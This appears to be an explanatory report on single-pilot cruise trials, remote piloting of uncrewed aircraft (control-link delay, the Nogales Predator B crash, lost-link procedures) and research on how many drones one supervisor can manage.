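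The pilots arrived at three in the morning after less than four hours' sleep. At 6:30, the first officer settled down to sleep in the cockpit seat, wearing electrodes that recorded sleep stages, and the captain flew alone. Two of the captains flew alone for the planned two and a half hours. For the other three crews, the destination airport closed after 67 minutes, so the captain had to wake the first officer. An engine caught fire three minutes later. The first two crews faced the same fire 40 minutes after the captain's time alone had ended.

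The pilots who were woken early were on average about as quick as the others with the urgent steps.

| Average time from the fire starting | Full segment (2 crews) | Segment cut short (3 crews) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fire button pressed | 0.9 minutes | 1.0 minutes |
| First extinguisher released | 1.0 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| Second extinguisher released | 1.8 minutes | 2.0 minutes |
| Fire warning cleared | 2.3 minutes | 6.1 minutes |

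Most of the difference in the last row came from one crew that took 11 minutes, and clearing the warning is not urgent. But in one of the three crews, the woken pilot did not consider himself fit to act, so the captain did both jobs. The captain managed this successfully, but with more effort.

These results are weak evidence about how dangerous grogginess is. The experiment had too few crews for a statistical test, and the two woken pilots with usable recordings had been in light sleep, which is probably easier to wake from. Grogginess also tends to affect speed less than accuracy. The experiment compared recently woken pilots with pilots who had been awake for about an hour, so it could not show whether solo cruising is as safe as ordinary two-pilot flying.

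The captains' main problem was staying alert. They rated their workload as comfortable or lower while flying alone, but four of the five reported high fatigue, and several believed they had briefly fallen asleep. Both captains who flew the full segment reported strong boredom. One said that in an emergency the exhausted pilot at the controls might be a bigger problem than the one who had just woken up. The captains had no coffee or food, which they would normally use to stay awake, and some avoided moving or using the radio for fear of disturbing their colleague. The researchers had no comparison group of ordinary crews, so they could not separate the effect of being alone from that of a very early start.

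Crews whose segments ended early also found it hard to work as a team again. The woken pilot was groggy and had missed more than an hour of the flight. The researchers had not given crews a specific procedure for briefing the woken pilot, and having one might help.

### Two and a half hours instead of 45 minutes

Airline pilots in Europe can already take turns napping in the cockpit, under a procedure called controlled rest. The nap may last up to 45 minutes. The pilot then has 20 minutes to recover before taking control, followed by a briefing. The planned solo segments would last 120 to 150 minutes. In the experiments, the 150 minutes included waking up and recovering, so the fairest comparison is with the full length of controlled rest, which can be about 65 minutes. The pilot flying would therefore be without an effective colleague for roughly twice as long as today.

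Grogginess after waking, or sleep inertia, slows thinking and impairs judgement. Zon and Roelen report that, according to the scientific literature, it lasts up to 35 minutes, which is longer than the recovery time in today's guidance or in either experiment. It is usually worst at first and then fades. Waking from deep sleep or in the middle of the night probably makes it worse, and a longer rest gives the sleeper more time to reach deep sleep. People are also poor judges of their own grogginess, which weakens the case for letting pilots decide when they are ready.

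A sudden loss of cabin pressure would leave a sleeping pilot no time to become fully alert. At 35,000 feet, people can act effectively for only about 15 to 30 seconds after it happens. The aircraft could start the descent itself, but the pilot would have to wake up, understand the alarm and put on a mask within that time.

Toilet breaks are also a problem. Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between them on average, but the lone pilot would have to stay strapped in. If the need became urgent, one pilot could be out of the cockpit while the other was barely awake.

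### What the study concluded

Zon and Roelen concluded that "an equivalent level of safety" between solo cruising and normal operations "can currently not be demonstrated". EASA's version of this conclusion takes current cockpit design as the reference and applies only within the limits of the research.

This does not show that solo cruising is unsafe. Anyone proposing it has to show that it would be as safe as flying with two pilots, and a proposal can fail for lack of evidence. In this case, the manufacturers had withheld details of their systems, and experiments with nine and five crews could reveal problems but not measure how often they would occur.

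Some doubts go beyond missing evidence, however. The researchers judged that existing sensors were worse than a second pilot at detecting incapacitation, and they found no adequate replacement for cross-checking. New equipment might solve both problems, but it would have to be built and shown to work.

### The dispute over solo cruising

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, welcomed the study as a sign that the concept was "not ready for takeoff". In a statement reproduced in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, it accused manufacturers and airlines of acting out of commercial interest. The International Transport Workers' Federation is campaigning for at least two pilots at every stage of every flight, and its *Safety Starts With 2* describes smaller crews as "cost-cutting sold as innovation".

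A commercial motive could affect how airlines use flying with one pilot at the controls, though it does not make the idea unsafe. Zon and Roelen expected little economic benefit unless regulators also allowed two-pilot crews to work longer hours. Pilots in the Munich experiment worried about this. If a flight were legal only because each pilot had slept, waking a colleague early could mean not reaching the destination. The pilot alone at the controls would then have a strong reason to put off asking for help.

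Airbus argues that its technology would let crews "better organise their presence in the cockpit during the cruise phase". *Three-quarters of European pilots report cockpit microsleeps, survey finds* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that 76 percent of 7,200 pilots surveyed for the European Cockpit Association said they had had a microsleep on duty in the previous month. The association has an interest in the subject, but the figure is high enough to take seriously even if the true one is much lower. It is a reason to give pilots more sleep, but also a reason to worry about leaving one of them alone at the controls. The Braunschweig results on rest were mixed. Of the two pilots who had a full rest, one was noticeably less tired afterwards than the captain and the other was not.

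Regulators have not rejected the idea outright. According to AviTrader, EASA's Andrea Boiardi believes the most advanced aircraft, such as the A350, would suit solo cruising because they exceed the minimum safety standards. Tim Perry, the Canadian president of the Air Line Pilots Association, maintained that having two pilots on the flight deck is safest. Boiardi's argument is strongest for technical failures, which the Munich pilots agreed were easier to handle in the A350 than in older aircraft. It is weaker for cases where the pilot falls asleep or becomes confused.

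### Replacing the second pilot for the whole flight

Small aircraft, including some business jets, already fly with one pilot. Regulators accept a lower level of safety for small aircraft, partly because they carry fewer people, so Roelen and van Droogenbroeck rejected simply extending this practice to airliners. They considered three substitutes for the missing pilot.

One option is to have someone on board who can back up the pilot, such as a flight attendant with some flight training. That person would need regular practice and would have to be on every flight, which would cancel part of the saving from using one pilot.

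Another option is to have a pilot on the ground. Assigning a ground pilot full-time to one aircraft would save no money and would make communication harder. Sharing one ground pilot among several flights could save money, but it raises the problems of supervising many aircraft at once. In either case, safety would depend on a secure and reliable link. A ground pilot who had been monitoring quiet flights might also suddenly have to deal with an emergency.

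The third is automation. If the only pilot collapses just after take-off or just before landing, the aircraft has to detect this almost instantly and take over, so Roelen and van Droogenbroeck concluded that it would need to be able to fly autonomously. The pilot would mostly monitor the aircraft and step in for unexpected decisions, a role that Bainbridge warned people perform badly.

A digital assistant could do part of the second pilot's job without flying the aircraft. Pilots in Munich asked for one that would suggest diversion airports based on the weather, the runway and any failures. They also wanted the aircraft to send failure data directly to the tablet-like device they use to calculate landing distances. An assistant like this could have warned that Lisbon was closed, or prompted the crews heading for London to confirm that they had meant to leave out reverse thrust. These are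 well-defined checks against available data. Detecting that a pilot has misunderstood the situation would be much harder, and a tired pilot might accept bad advice from the assistant.

In mid-2025, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck judged that automation still lacked a trained pilot's critical thinking and grasp of context. AI has improved quickly since then, but an automated assistant on an airliner would also have to be dependable in rare emergencies and keep working after the kinds of failure that make a pilot need it most.

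### What regulators have done since

In January 2025, before the study ended, EASA moved its target for a decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030, as Goytia reported in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (2025). The agency now wants manufacturers to develop a "smart cockpit" that reduces pilots' workload, monitors their alertness and protects against security threats. These systems would first have to be proven on ordinary flights with two pilots.

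This order is sensible because a second pilot is there if the new equipment fails. Ordinary flights should quickly show how often a drowsiness monitor raises false alarms. They will provide much less evidence about sudden collapse, which is so rare that an airline could fly for years without a case, so manufacturers would still need simulations and deliberate tests to show that their systems can detect it.

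*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA is also moving toward separate AI requirements for different areas of aviation. In September 2026, developers demonstrated AI systems for the cockpit in Cologne, where the agency is based (Ryan, 2026).

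## Flying from the ground: displays, delay and loss of the control link

A pilot on the ground is one possible substitute for an airliner's second pilot. Large uncrewed aircraft already have a remote pilot as their only pilot. The remote pilot works at a ground control station, which may be a trailer beside the runway or a room on another continent. The control link carries every reading from the aircraft and every command to it.

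### From the pilot's hand to the aircraft and back

When a remote pilot enters a new heading, the ground station's computer turns it into a data message, and an antenna transmits it to the aircraft directly or through a satellite. A receiver on the aircraft decodes the message, and the autopilot begins the turn. Sensors measure the aircraft's heading, and the reading travels back over the link to the pilot's screen.

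*Effects of Unmanned Aircraft Voice Communication Delay* (Hayashi, Keeler and colleagues, 2022) cites estimates of the one-way delay that such links can achieve, from RTCA, a US body that develops standards for aviation electronics. If the return trip takes as long as the outward one, the delays in milliseconds (ms) add up roughly as follows.

| Stage | Direct radio | Geostationary satellite |
| --- | --- | --- |
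| Command travels to the aircraft at the speed of light | under 1 ms | about 250 ms |
| Equipment processes and relays the command | about 225 ms | about 470 ms |
| Reading returns to the pilot's screen | 226 ms | 720 ms |
| Total | about 450 ms | about 1,440 ms |

Hobbs's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* gives a lower delay for direct radio, about 100 ms each way through a nearby antenna, and a round trip of 1,000 ms or more by satellite. None of these figures includes the aircraft's own response time. Satellite delays can also exceed the estimate if the signal has to cross a long network on the ground.

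Delays like these make hand-flying dangerous. If a gust tips a wing, the pilot sees it late, corrects it, and then sees no effect for more than a second, so the natural reaction is to correct harder. The aircraft then receives both corrections and rolls too far the other way. This is worst when the delay is half the time of one full swing, because each correction then arrives when the aircraft has tipped the other way, and pushes it further in that direction. With a delay of 1.44 seconds, this happens to a swing lasting about 2.9 seconds, even if the pilot reacts instantly.

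Hobbs notes that even delays under 100 ms can affect tasks in which a person continually corrects an error, and that a varying delay is harder to handle than a constant one. Singh (2025), in *Cognitive and Performance Effects of Latency and Sensitivity in Drone Control*, used electrodes to record people's brain activity as they flew drones with delays of 10, 50 and 100 ms. When the drone's response was out of step with the pilot, the recordings changed in ways that researchers usually associate with greater mental effort.

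Designers therefore leave the fast corrections to an autopilot on the aircraft, which can sense and counter a gust without a link. The pilot sends commands that stay valid for longer, such as "fly this heading", "hold this altitude" or "follow this route". A one-second delay hardly matters when the aircraft will hold a heading for ten minutes, and the aircraft can keep flying if the link drops out. On one Predator B, a large surveillance aircraft, the backup satellite link worked only while the autopilot was holding altitude, speed and heading, according to the NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007).

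Supervising an autopilot from the ground carries the same risk of mode confusion as supervising one from a cockpit. One remote pilot told Hobbs and his colleagues about an aircraft that turned the wrong way when put into a holding pattern. The pilot overrode it and tried again, but it turned the wrong way a second time before the pilot eventually redirected it.

The link usually also carries the pilot's voice to the aircraft, where a radio broadcasts it to controllers and other pilots. Hayashi and colleagues tested this arrangement with eight retired controllers and eight remote pilots, who handled a simulated cargo turboprop among other traffic north of San Francisco. The one-way voice delay was 400, 900 or 2,000 ms, all above the 390 ms that people in the field often treat as the FAA's limit. With the 2,000 ms delay, people talked over each other more often, and more of the remote pilot's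 traffic alerts escalated. That delay increased the controllers' workload only in heavy traffic. The results suggest that some voice delay is tolerable, but the experiment did not test delayed flight commands.

### What a remote pilot cannot feel

A pilot on board can hear hail on the fuselage, smell smoke, feel turbulence and see ice building up on the windscreen. A remote pilot can learn of these only from a screen, and only if the aircraft has a sensor for them. Cameras help, but some give only a narrow view. Hobbs mentions a remote pilot who was apparently unaware that the aircraft was upside down shortly before it crashed.

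Less dramatic cases may be more typical. A pilot in the same focus groups had told an aircraft to level off at about 5,000 feet, but its throttle was stuck and it kept climbing. Someone on board could have felt the aircraft still climbing, but the remote pilot had only delayed digital readings and did not realise what was happening until it was 300 feet too high.

Ground stations mostly give pilots numbers, text, maps, camera images and warning tones. They could also use vibration or more informative sounds. Hobbs wanted research into which cues help pilots most and whether the benefit would justify the added cost and complexity.

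The pilot also has to watch the control link, which nobody in a cockpit has to do. Some pilots told Hobbs's group that they judged the link partly by whether the camera picture was turning "snowy". In April 2015, a Predator ran off a runway during take-off and lost its landing gear. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Weak Link* reports that the crew had not realised their ground transmitter was working badly and had stayed on the default frequency instead of changing to the assigned one.

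In 2015 the US Air Force lost its MQ-9s, the military version of the Predator B, at a rate of 4.0 per 100,000 flying hours, compared with 0.41 for its crewed aircraft. Hobbs attributes part of this gap to uncertified components and a lack of backup systems, so we cannot attribute all of the gap to taking the pilot out of the aircraft.

A ground station need not look like a cockpit. In a discussion among pilots recorded in the National Academies' *Considerations for a Remote Pilot in Command* (2018), David Arterburn and Kurt Carraway argued that designers should start from what the remote pilot does. If the aircraft handles a task by itself, the traditional layout of the instruments for that task may no longer matter, but a pilot who deals with air traffic control still needs the basic flight instruments.

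Carraway had taught pilots to fly the Global Hawk, a jet-powered surveillance aircraft that lands itself. His unit spent much more time teaching the aircraft's logic than landings, because a pilot who does not know how the aircraft will react to a failure cannot plan ahead.

NASA has tried to show that logic on screen. *MPATH (Measuring Performance for Autonomy Teaming with Humans) Ground Control Station*, by Politowicz, Chancey and colleagues, describes a modified version of a popular free program for flying drones. It groups related information in movable panels, some of which show what the drone's automatic systems are doing, such as steering around traffic or choosing a place for an emergency landing.

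Six operators used the program for 17 simulated flights each, and seven used it to fly real drones while observers in the field kept the aircraft in sight. Everyone controlled one drone at a time. In a questionnaire afterwards, with 18 questions answered on a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the program's usability and interface highly and the quality of its information slightly lower.

These ratings are only modest evidence for the design. The operators all came from the NASA centre that developed the software, and the questionnaire measured their opinions, not their mistakes. The studies also did not compare the new version with the original. The most serious limitation is that the drones could not transmit the data the automation panels needed, so the studies barely tested the panels, which were the most promising idea.

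### The Nogales crash: one lever with two functions

On the night of 25 April 2006, a Predator B with a 66-foot wingspan was patrolling the Mexican border for US Customs and Border Protection. A pilot employed by its manufacturer, General Atomics, was flying it from an airfield in Sierra Vista, Arizona.

The ground station had two nearly identical consoles. The pilot normally used one, and a Border Patrol agent used the other to operate the camera. Both had the same lever, but its function depended on which console was flying the aircraft.

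| Lever position | On the console flying the aircraft | On the console operating the camera |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forward | Fuel on | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Fuel off | Locks the iris |
| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind | Closes the iris |

The camera operator's lever was usually in the middle, so a pilot who took control from that console without first moving the lever forward would shut down the engine.

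The station's log listed 16 console freezes since December 2005. The flight had left late because one console could not connect to the aircraft until a technician swapped circuit cards between the two consoles.

The pilot's console froze soon after he began his second shift at 3:00 a.m., so he moved to the other one. He was in a hurry and did not use the checklist, which required him to match the levers on the two consoles and have a pilot in each seat before transferring control. When he made the transfer at 3:32:57, the engine lost its fuel supply.

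A warning that the engine had stopped appeared four seconds later, on a screen that could show many other warnings in no order of priority. The station used the same tone for every fault, and the technician thought the tone meant the satellite link had failed. The console's upper screen could have shown the engine readings in red, but it was still set up for the camera. The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why, and he found it hard to tell whether the second console had frozen too.

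He and the technician decided to turn off the ground transmitter, expecting the aircraft to detect the lost link, climb to 15,000 feet and fly a pre-set route until they could reconnect. But without engine power, it sank below the ground antenna's line of sight. It had already switched off its satellite link and transponder to save battery power. It could not restart its engine because its automatic ignition depended on the satellite equipment and its software could not reopen the fuel valve. It crashed at about 3:50, within 100 yards of a house, and injured nobody.

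About two minutes passed between the engine warning and the loss of all data from the aircraft. The second console had been working, and the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) concludes that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the problem quickly. When the crew cut the link, they lost their best chance of saving the aircraft.

In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB cited the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of an instructor. The border agency had allowed him to fly only when an instructor was in the control station. He had 27 hours on the Predator B and 519 on the older Predator A, whose console had no such lever to match.

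The recommendation letter puts more weight on the design, and I think rightly so.

The engine of a similar Coast Guard aircraft had stopped in 2004 after its crew switched operating positions and cut off the fuel, but the crew restarted it. A checklist is a weak safeguard against this error, because pilots are most likely to skip it in the kind of emergency that makes them change consoles. After the crash, the NTSB learned of a proposal to block any transfer of control while the levers were set differently, which would prevent the error even when a pilot was rushing.

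Similar problems have continued on military aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Human Error Doomed Reaper* describes how an MQ-9 was lost in Nevada after technicians misconfigured the throttle in the ground station. The pilot who did the preflight inspection skipped parts of the checklist and missed the error, and a different pilot then flew the aircraft.

Another MQ-9 crashed just beyond the end of a runway in Africa on 11 February 2024. Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Accident Investigation Report Released* puts the loss at $25.8 million. Thrust was decreasing after the change to manual control, and investigators used a simulator to determine that the pilot had 18 seconds to respond, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pilot Errors Led to $25 Million Loss of MQ-9 Drone in Africa*. They criticised the pilot for making an emergency radio call before analysing the problem. A pilot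 on board might have felt the loss of thrust sooner, although the investigators' finding does not depend on that.

### What the aircraft does when the link fails

Several links are more reliable than one, but they do not fail independently. uAvionix's *Conducting Extended BVLOS Operations in challenging terrain* reports that, in tests over difficult terrain, a direct radio link was available 90.19 percent of the time, a mobile phone network 97.37 percent and a satellite link 98.51 percent. Switching automatically among them raised availability to 99.98 percent. If the three had failed independently, availability would have been about 99.996 percent, with roughly a fifth of the downtime. Hills that block two links at once could explain the difference, as could imperfect switching.

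Every uncrewed aircraft that depends on a link therefore needs a plan for losing it. The Sierra Leone Civil Aviation Authority's *Communication Systems and Procedures Relating to Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems C2 Link* (2024) puts ICAO's standards on the subject into national law. Combined with Hobbs's description of how aircraft behave, it gives the following sequence:

1. The system detects that the link is missing, intermittent, corrupted or too slow.
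2. A timer starts, and the aircraft carries on with its last command. If the link recovers in time, the pilot resumes normal control.
3. When the time runs out, the system declares the link lost. The transponder can send a special code to tell controllers.
4. The aircraft follows its pre-set route and altitudes.
5. If the link returns, the pilot has to take a deliberate action to resume control. Otherwise the aircraft lands itself, if it can, or eventually comes down some other way.

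The waiting time is a compromise. Near an airport, it may be safe to wait only a few seconds, but elsewhere an aircraft may be able to stay on its planned route for much longer. If the timer is too short, brief interruptions send the aircraft off course. One pilot's aircraft kept turning for home and then coming back, which wasted fuel, so the pilot set the timer to run for almost the whole mission. That stopped the turns, but the aircraft would then keep following its last command through a long outage. If the link failed during a temporary turn towards high ground, the aircraft could keep flying towards it because the pilot would be unable to send the next heading.

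What an aircraft does after losing its control link depends heavily on its route and altitude settings, as the Predator B at Nogales shows. Its software normally turned the aircraft to a pre-set heading and made it climb at full power for 51 seconds, but skipped the climb if the aircraft was already near or above its lost-link altitude. The aircraft then flew at that altitude to a point 2.5 nautical miles away and continued along a stored route.

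The pilot who prepared the mission had set the initial altitude to 9,000 feet, and nobody increased it when the aircraft moved to an area that required a higher setting. Even with a working engine, the aircraft could have descended from 15,000 feet and left its reserved airspace, which began at 14,000 feet. Flying lower would also have made it harder to regain the radio link. The pilots did not fully understand this logic, and the operator had changed some of the routes without telling air traffic control.

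That aircraft could not land without a link, so it would have circled until it ran out of fuel and crashed somewhere along its route. The people who chose the route had checked it only against satellite pictures on a website, and some of the pictures were up to three years old. The NTSB asked for routes that kept the risk to people on the ground low and ended in a safe place to crash.

A good plan can also become dangerous as the flight goes on. Hobbs cites research suggesting that pilots may need to update the plan as often as every ten minutes. In one case, an out-of-date plan would have sent the aircraft into terrain on its way to the next waypoint, but the incoming crew noticed the error when they took over.

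Detection can go wrong even when the radio works. In August 2021, the workstation controlling a Global Hawk froze during a flight from Grand Forks Air Force Base in North Dakota. The aircraft headed home automatically but did not descend as it should have, so it arrived too high, missed the runway and crashed. Marchbank quotes the Air Force's finding that it would have made a normal approach if the pilot had cut the link.

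In both the Nogales and Global Hawk cases, a frozen screen made the fault hard to locate. The Nogales crew cut a link they could still have used, and the Global Hawk pilot kept a link that had become useless. ICAO's standards allow either the system or the pilot to declare a lost link, but the pilot can only make that decision well if the station shows whether the screen, the computer or the radio has failed.

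Losing the control link usually cuts off the pilot's radio too, just when controllers need to know what the aircraft will do. In one such case, the crew did not have the controllers' phone number and took a few minutes to find it.

### Handing the aircraft to another station

A long flight may span several pilots' shifts, and a crew near the runway may handle take-off and landing while another crew flies the rest. Hobbs pointed out to Marchbank that the pilot taking over may be on another continent, and that the previous pilot may then go home. An airline pilot who goes to rest stays on board and can answer questions.

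Under Sierra Leone's version of the ICAO standards, a handover may begin only if the receiving station can confirm that its link to the aircraft is good enough. The crew handing over must first report the link quality, and the operations manual must set out the procedure and wording.

The controls at the new station may be set incorrectly even when the link is good. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Failure to Calibrate* describes a crew that tried to take over an MQ-9 without calibrating their station for that type of aircraft. The aircraft went into reverse thrust in flight, stalled and lost height, and its flight controls failed. The previous crew regained partial control but could not land it, so the instructor deliberately crashed it in a remote area.

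The Nogales accident also involved a handover, between two consoles in the same room. In both cases, software could have compared the settings at the two positions and blocked the transfer until they matched. Handovers still have some safety benefit, because they bring in someone who has not been looking at the same screen for hours. The crew with the out-of-date lost-link plan discovered the problem this way.

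### Remotely piloted cargo aircraft

When the Predator B crashed near Nogales, its operator could not certify that it was airworthy. The FAA had temporarily waived the requirement to do so, partly for national security reasons. A company that wants to fly freight across borders needs a more regular approval process.

ICAO has adopted standards for remotely piloted aircraft, which are due to apply from 26 November 2026. Uniting Aviation's *Paving the way for safe and efficient remotely piloted aircraft systems* explains that they set requirements for international flights and for the certificate an operator must hold. Related standards cover the approval of the aircraft and of the ground station, and the latter is important after accidents like the one at Nogales. Freight News quotes ICAO Council president Salvatore Sciacchitano as saying that countries can use the standards in the near term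 to certify aircraft for international cargo. Standards for carrying passengers are to follow.

ICAO describes the result as the "basic building blocks" of a regulatory framework. That is fair, because the standards do not themselves certify any aircraft. Each country has to put them into its own law, as Sierra Leone has done, and each manufacturer has to show that its design complies.

Some difficult choices also remain open. Sierra Leone's rules, for example, require a waiting time before the system declares a lost link, but require only that its length suit the airspace. A cargo operator and its regulator therefore still have to decide how many seconds an aircraft may fly on its last command near a busy airport.

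## One person supervising several aircraft

Moving pilots to the ground does not reduce the number needed if each aircraft still requires its own. *A Framework for Dynamic Architecture and Functional Allocations for Increasing Airspace Autonomy*, by Sakakeeny, Idris and colleagues, describes NASA's interest in having a few remote pilots share many aircraft. The aim is to cut costs and depend less on scarce pilots, especially for cargo. Politowicz and colleagues expect drones and air taxis to need the same arrangement once demand grows. The case is clearest for parcel delivery, where the revenue from a few small orders an hour would have to cover the wages of a pilot watching a single drone.

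### From flying to handling exceptions

At Wing, a drone delivery company owned by Alphabet, one pilot already supervises several drones. Wing's software assigns orders to the drones, which fly the deliveries by themselves while the pilot watches for crewed aircraft and bad weather. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) reports that the pilot has essentially two commands. One pauses the system so that no more drones take off, and the other, which pilots very rarely use, tells drones to land immediately.

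One person supervising several aircraft manages by exception. The automation does the routine work, and the person steps in when something unusual happens. Who has to notice the problem matters a great deal. The supervisor can wait for an alert if the software detects problems, but otherwise has to stay vigilant even when nothing is happening, and the out-of-the-loop problem then applies to a whole fleet.

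### The fan-out estimate

Suppose that an aircraft can look after itself for 300 seconds on average before it needs help, and that helping it takes 30 seconds. The first figure is its neglect time and the second is its interaction time. Each aircraft then goes through a cycle of 330 seconds and occupies the supervisor for 30 of them. The supervisor can fit 330 ÷ 30 = 11 such turns into one cycle, and can therefore look after 11 aircraft. This number is called the fan-out, and researchers first used it for robots on the ground:

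fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

The "+ 1" is the aircraft that the supervisor is helping while the others fly by themselves.

The formula assumes that each new problem arrives just as the last one ends, so a supervisor with 11 aircraft is busy every second. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Under that limit, the supervisor in this example could handle only seven aircraft.

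Cummings and Mitchell also pointed out that aircraft often have to wait for help. An aircraft may wait in a queue because the supervisor is busy with another one, or it may wait because the supervisor has not noticed that it has a problem. They added this waiting time to the interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each aircraft in the example waits 45 seconds whenever it needs help, the estimate falls by more than half, to 300 ÷ (30 + 45) + 1 = 5 aircraft.

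The second formula is looser than the first. An aircraft in a queue does not use up any of the supervisor's time, so adding its wait to the interaction time is a penalty for late help. Queues also get longer as the fleet grows, so a waiting time measured with four aircraft would be too low for ten. Cummings and Mitchell offered the result as an upper limit, not a forecast of how many aircraft a person could control.

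### Most of the waiting came from not noticing

Cummings and Mitchell measured the waiting by having 12 people each supervise four simulated military drones attacking air defences. Nine had some experience as pilots, but none had operated drones professionally. Each person flew two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a change of plan and one with 13. The simulation ran several times faster than real time.

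Each participant used one of four versions of a planning display. The simplest was a table of times and targets, and the second showed the same information as a timeline. The third also warned of busy periods ahead and recommended changes to the schedule. The fourth armed and fired the weapons automatically unless the participant vetoed this within 30 seconds.

Failure to notice a problem accounted for 63 percent of waiting time in the easier session and 72 percent in the harder one. Including the waiting times in the harder session lowered the estimated fan-out, the number of aircraft one person can supervise, by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the display. The reduction was 36 percent even with the most automated display, which left people the least to do.

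People using the version that recommended changes unexpectedly became so absorbed in smoothing out predicted busy periods that they overlooked drones that needed help at that moment. Only three people used each version, which is too few to rank the displays reliably, but the experiment does show that a helpful tool can take attention away from the fleet.

### When every aircraft needs help at once

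Fan-out, the number of aircraft one person can supervise at once, is calculated from averages, which don't show how problems are spread over time. Engine faults on different aircraft are mostly independent, so they usually occur one at a time. But a thunderstorm, a closed block of airspace or a failed ground station can affect the whole fleet in the same minute.

If all 11 aircraft in the example need 30 seconds of help at the same moment, the last one waits five minutes and the average wait is two and a half minutes. Even with the more cautious fleet of five, the last aircraft waits two minutes. Now suppose that no aircraft can safely wait more than 60 seconds. The supervisor can start on the first immediately, on the second after 30 seconds and on the third after 60, so the limit is three aircraft:

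aircraft per supervisor in a shared emergency = longest safe wait ÷ interaction time + 1

The formula no longer includes neglect time, so making aircraft more reliable in normal flight raises the everyday fan-out but does not help in a shared emergency. A supervisor can get a large fleet through one only if each aircraft can wait safely for longer or one action can help many aircraft.

*A Remote, Human-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Multiple-Drone Delivery Operation* (Sadler, Chandarana and colleagues, 2022) describes a NASA simulation in which pilots supervised delivery drones. Airspace closed without warning, so several drones needed new routes at once. With automated support, the pilots rerouted the drones faster and more efficiently, and reported a much lower workload. The support didn't make them better at keeping drones out of the closed area, because they nearly always managed that without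 it. Hills made the task harder because pilots often had to send a drone more than one revised route before it cleared the hills.

The pilots could not come to the laboratory because of the pandemic, so they spoke their commands to a researcher who entered them. This probably lengthened response times, although it affected the automated and manual conditions alike. More importantly, the task was easy enough that almost everyone succeeded. The experiment therefore shows that automation saves effort in a shared emergency, but not how large a fleet would have to be before people started to fail without automation.

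### Seventy-six drones or ten?

Two recent experiments seem to disagree about how many drones one person can supervise.

Adams and colleagues studied six Wing pilots, who supervised simulated deliveries around Dallas in two one-hour sessions. On average, about 30 drones were in the air in the first session and 76 in the second, with a maximum of 96. During each session, one crewed aircraft approached, then two more, and then the weather turned bad enough that the pilot should have paused deliveries.

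The researchers estimated workload on a scale from 0 to 100, using sensors that recorded signals such as heart rate, breathing and eye movements. They counted a score of 60 or above as overload. The average was about 29 in both sessions. The pilots correctly answered 93 percent of questions about the situation with the smaller fleet and 96 percent with the larger one.

Common workload software assumes that every additional drone adds the same amount of work, which would make 76 drones about two and a half times as demanding as 30. The researchers had expected a gentler increase, because people can scan a display efficiently. They used the formula

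workload = a × (1 + 0.5 × ln n)

where *a* is the workload of watching one drone, *n* is the number of drones and ln is the natural logarithm. This predicts an increase of only about 18 percent. Even so, it put the pilots far into overload in both sessions, and the measurements showed no increase at all.

Adams and colleagues overstated their findings when they wrote that the results "debunk the traditional theory" that more drones make a pilot perform worse. No drone broke down or needed individual help, and the researchers left out the command to land immediately. The pilots only had to decide whether to pause the whole system, which takes the same effort with 30 drones as with 76. They also always supervised the larger fleet second, when they had already practised.

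The high scores on the questions are less reassuring than they look because the right answer was usually that the pilot did not expect to change anything. The bad weather was one of the few events that called for action, and with the smaller fleet, four of the six pilots had not responded correctly about two minutes after the report changed. Three still had not after more than five minutes, although the pilots had been told roughly when to expect an update. They did better in the second session, probably because they had learned to look for the update. The change may have been easier to miss because the weather appeared as a line of coded text with no alarm, in place of the pilots' normal weather tools. One pilot also failed in both sessions to identify an approaching crewed aircraft when asked about it.

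The pilots rated their workload as low, sometimes low enough to count as underload. In this kind of work, underload may be a bigger danger than having too many drones to supervise.

The second experiment gave people more to do for each drone. In *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), six experienced drone pilots supervised simulated inspections of city buildings. They wore a headset that showed the buildings and drones as a three-dimensional miniature, and could take over any drone or draw a new route for it. Drones sometimes lost their satellite positioning and needed rescuing, more often in larger fleets. The researchers paused each seven-minute session three times, hid the display and asked the pilots questions.

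| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score on drones' status and safety (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Score on progress of the inspection (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Pilots' rating of their workload (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

The pilots kept a fair idea of how the inspection was going, but lost track of individual drones once the number reached somewhere between five and ten. With five drones, they looked for ways to finish inspecting the buildings sooner, but with 15 they mostly left the drones alone and reacted to alarms. One pilot considered five comfortable, said ten would be "pushing it", and would supervise 15 only in a simulator.

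The drop in the last row may have little to do with the pilots. Fifteen drones covered about 480 of the 532 inspection points on average, so the drones may have been running out of points to inspect.

Xu and colleagues had also calculated a fan-out of 10.6 from times measured in the simulator. They treat it as an upper limit, since delays and unreliable equipment would lower it in real flights. Scores for awareness of the drones' status had already fallen sharply at ten drones, which supports this caution. But the limit can't be determined precisely from this experiment, because it had only six pilots and they varied widely.

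The two results are compatible. The number of Wing drones hardly mattered because they needed no individual help, whereas the inspection drones did, so larger fleets needed more help. A ratio of aircraft to supervisors from one operation therefore means little for another unless the aircraft need a person equally often and for the same reasons.

### Radio calls and hazards

Communication requirements can affect a supervisor's workload and performance more than the number of aircraft does, according to research reported in Aptima's *NASA Ames March meeting continues progress to integrate unmanned aircraft systems*, a contractor's account of a NASA working group's 2025 meeting.

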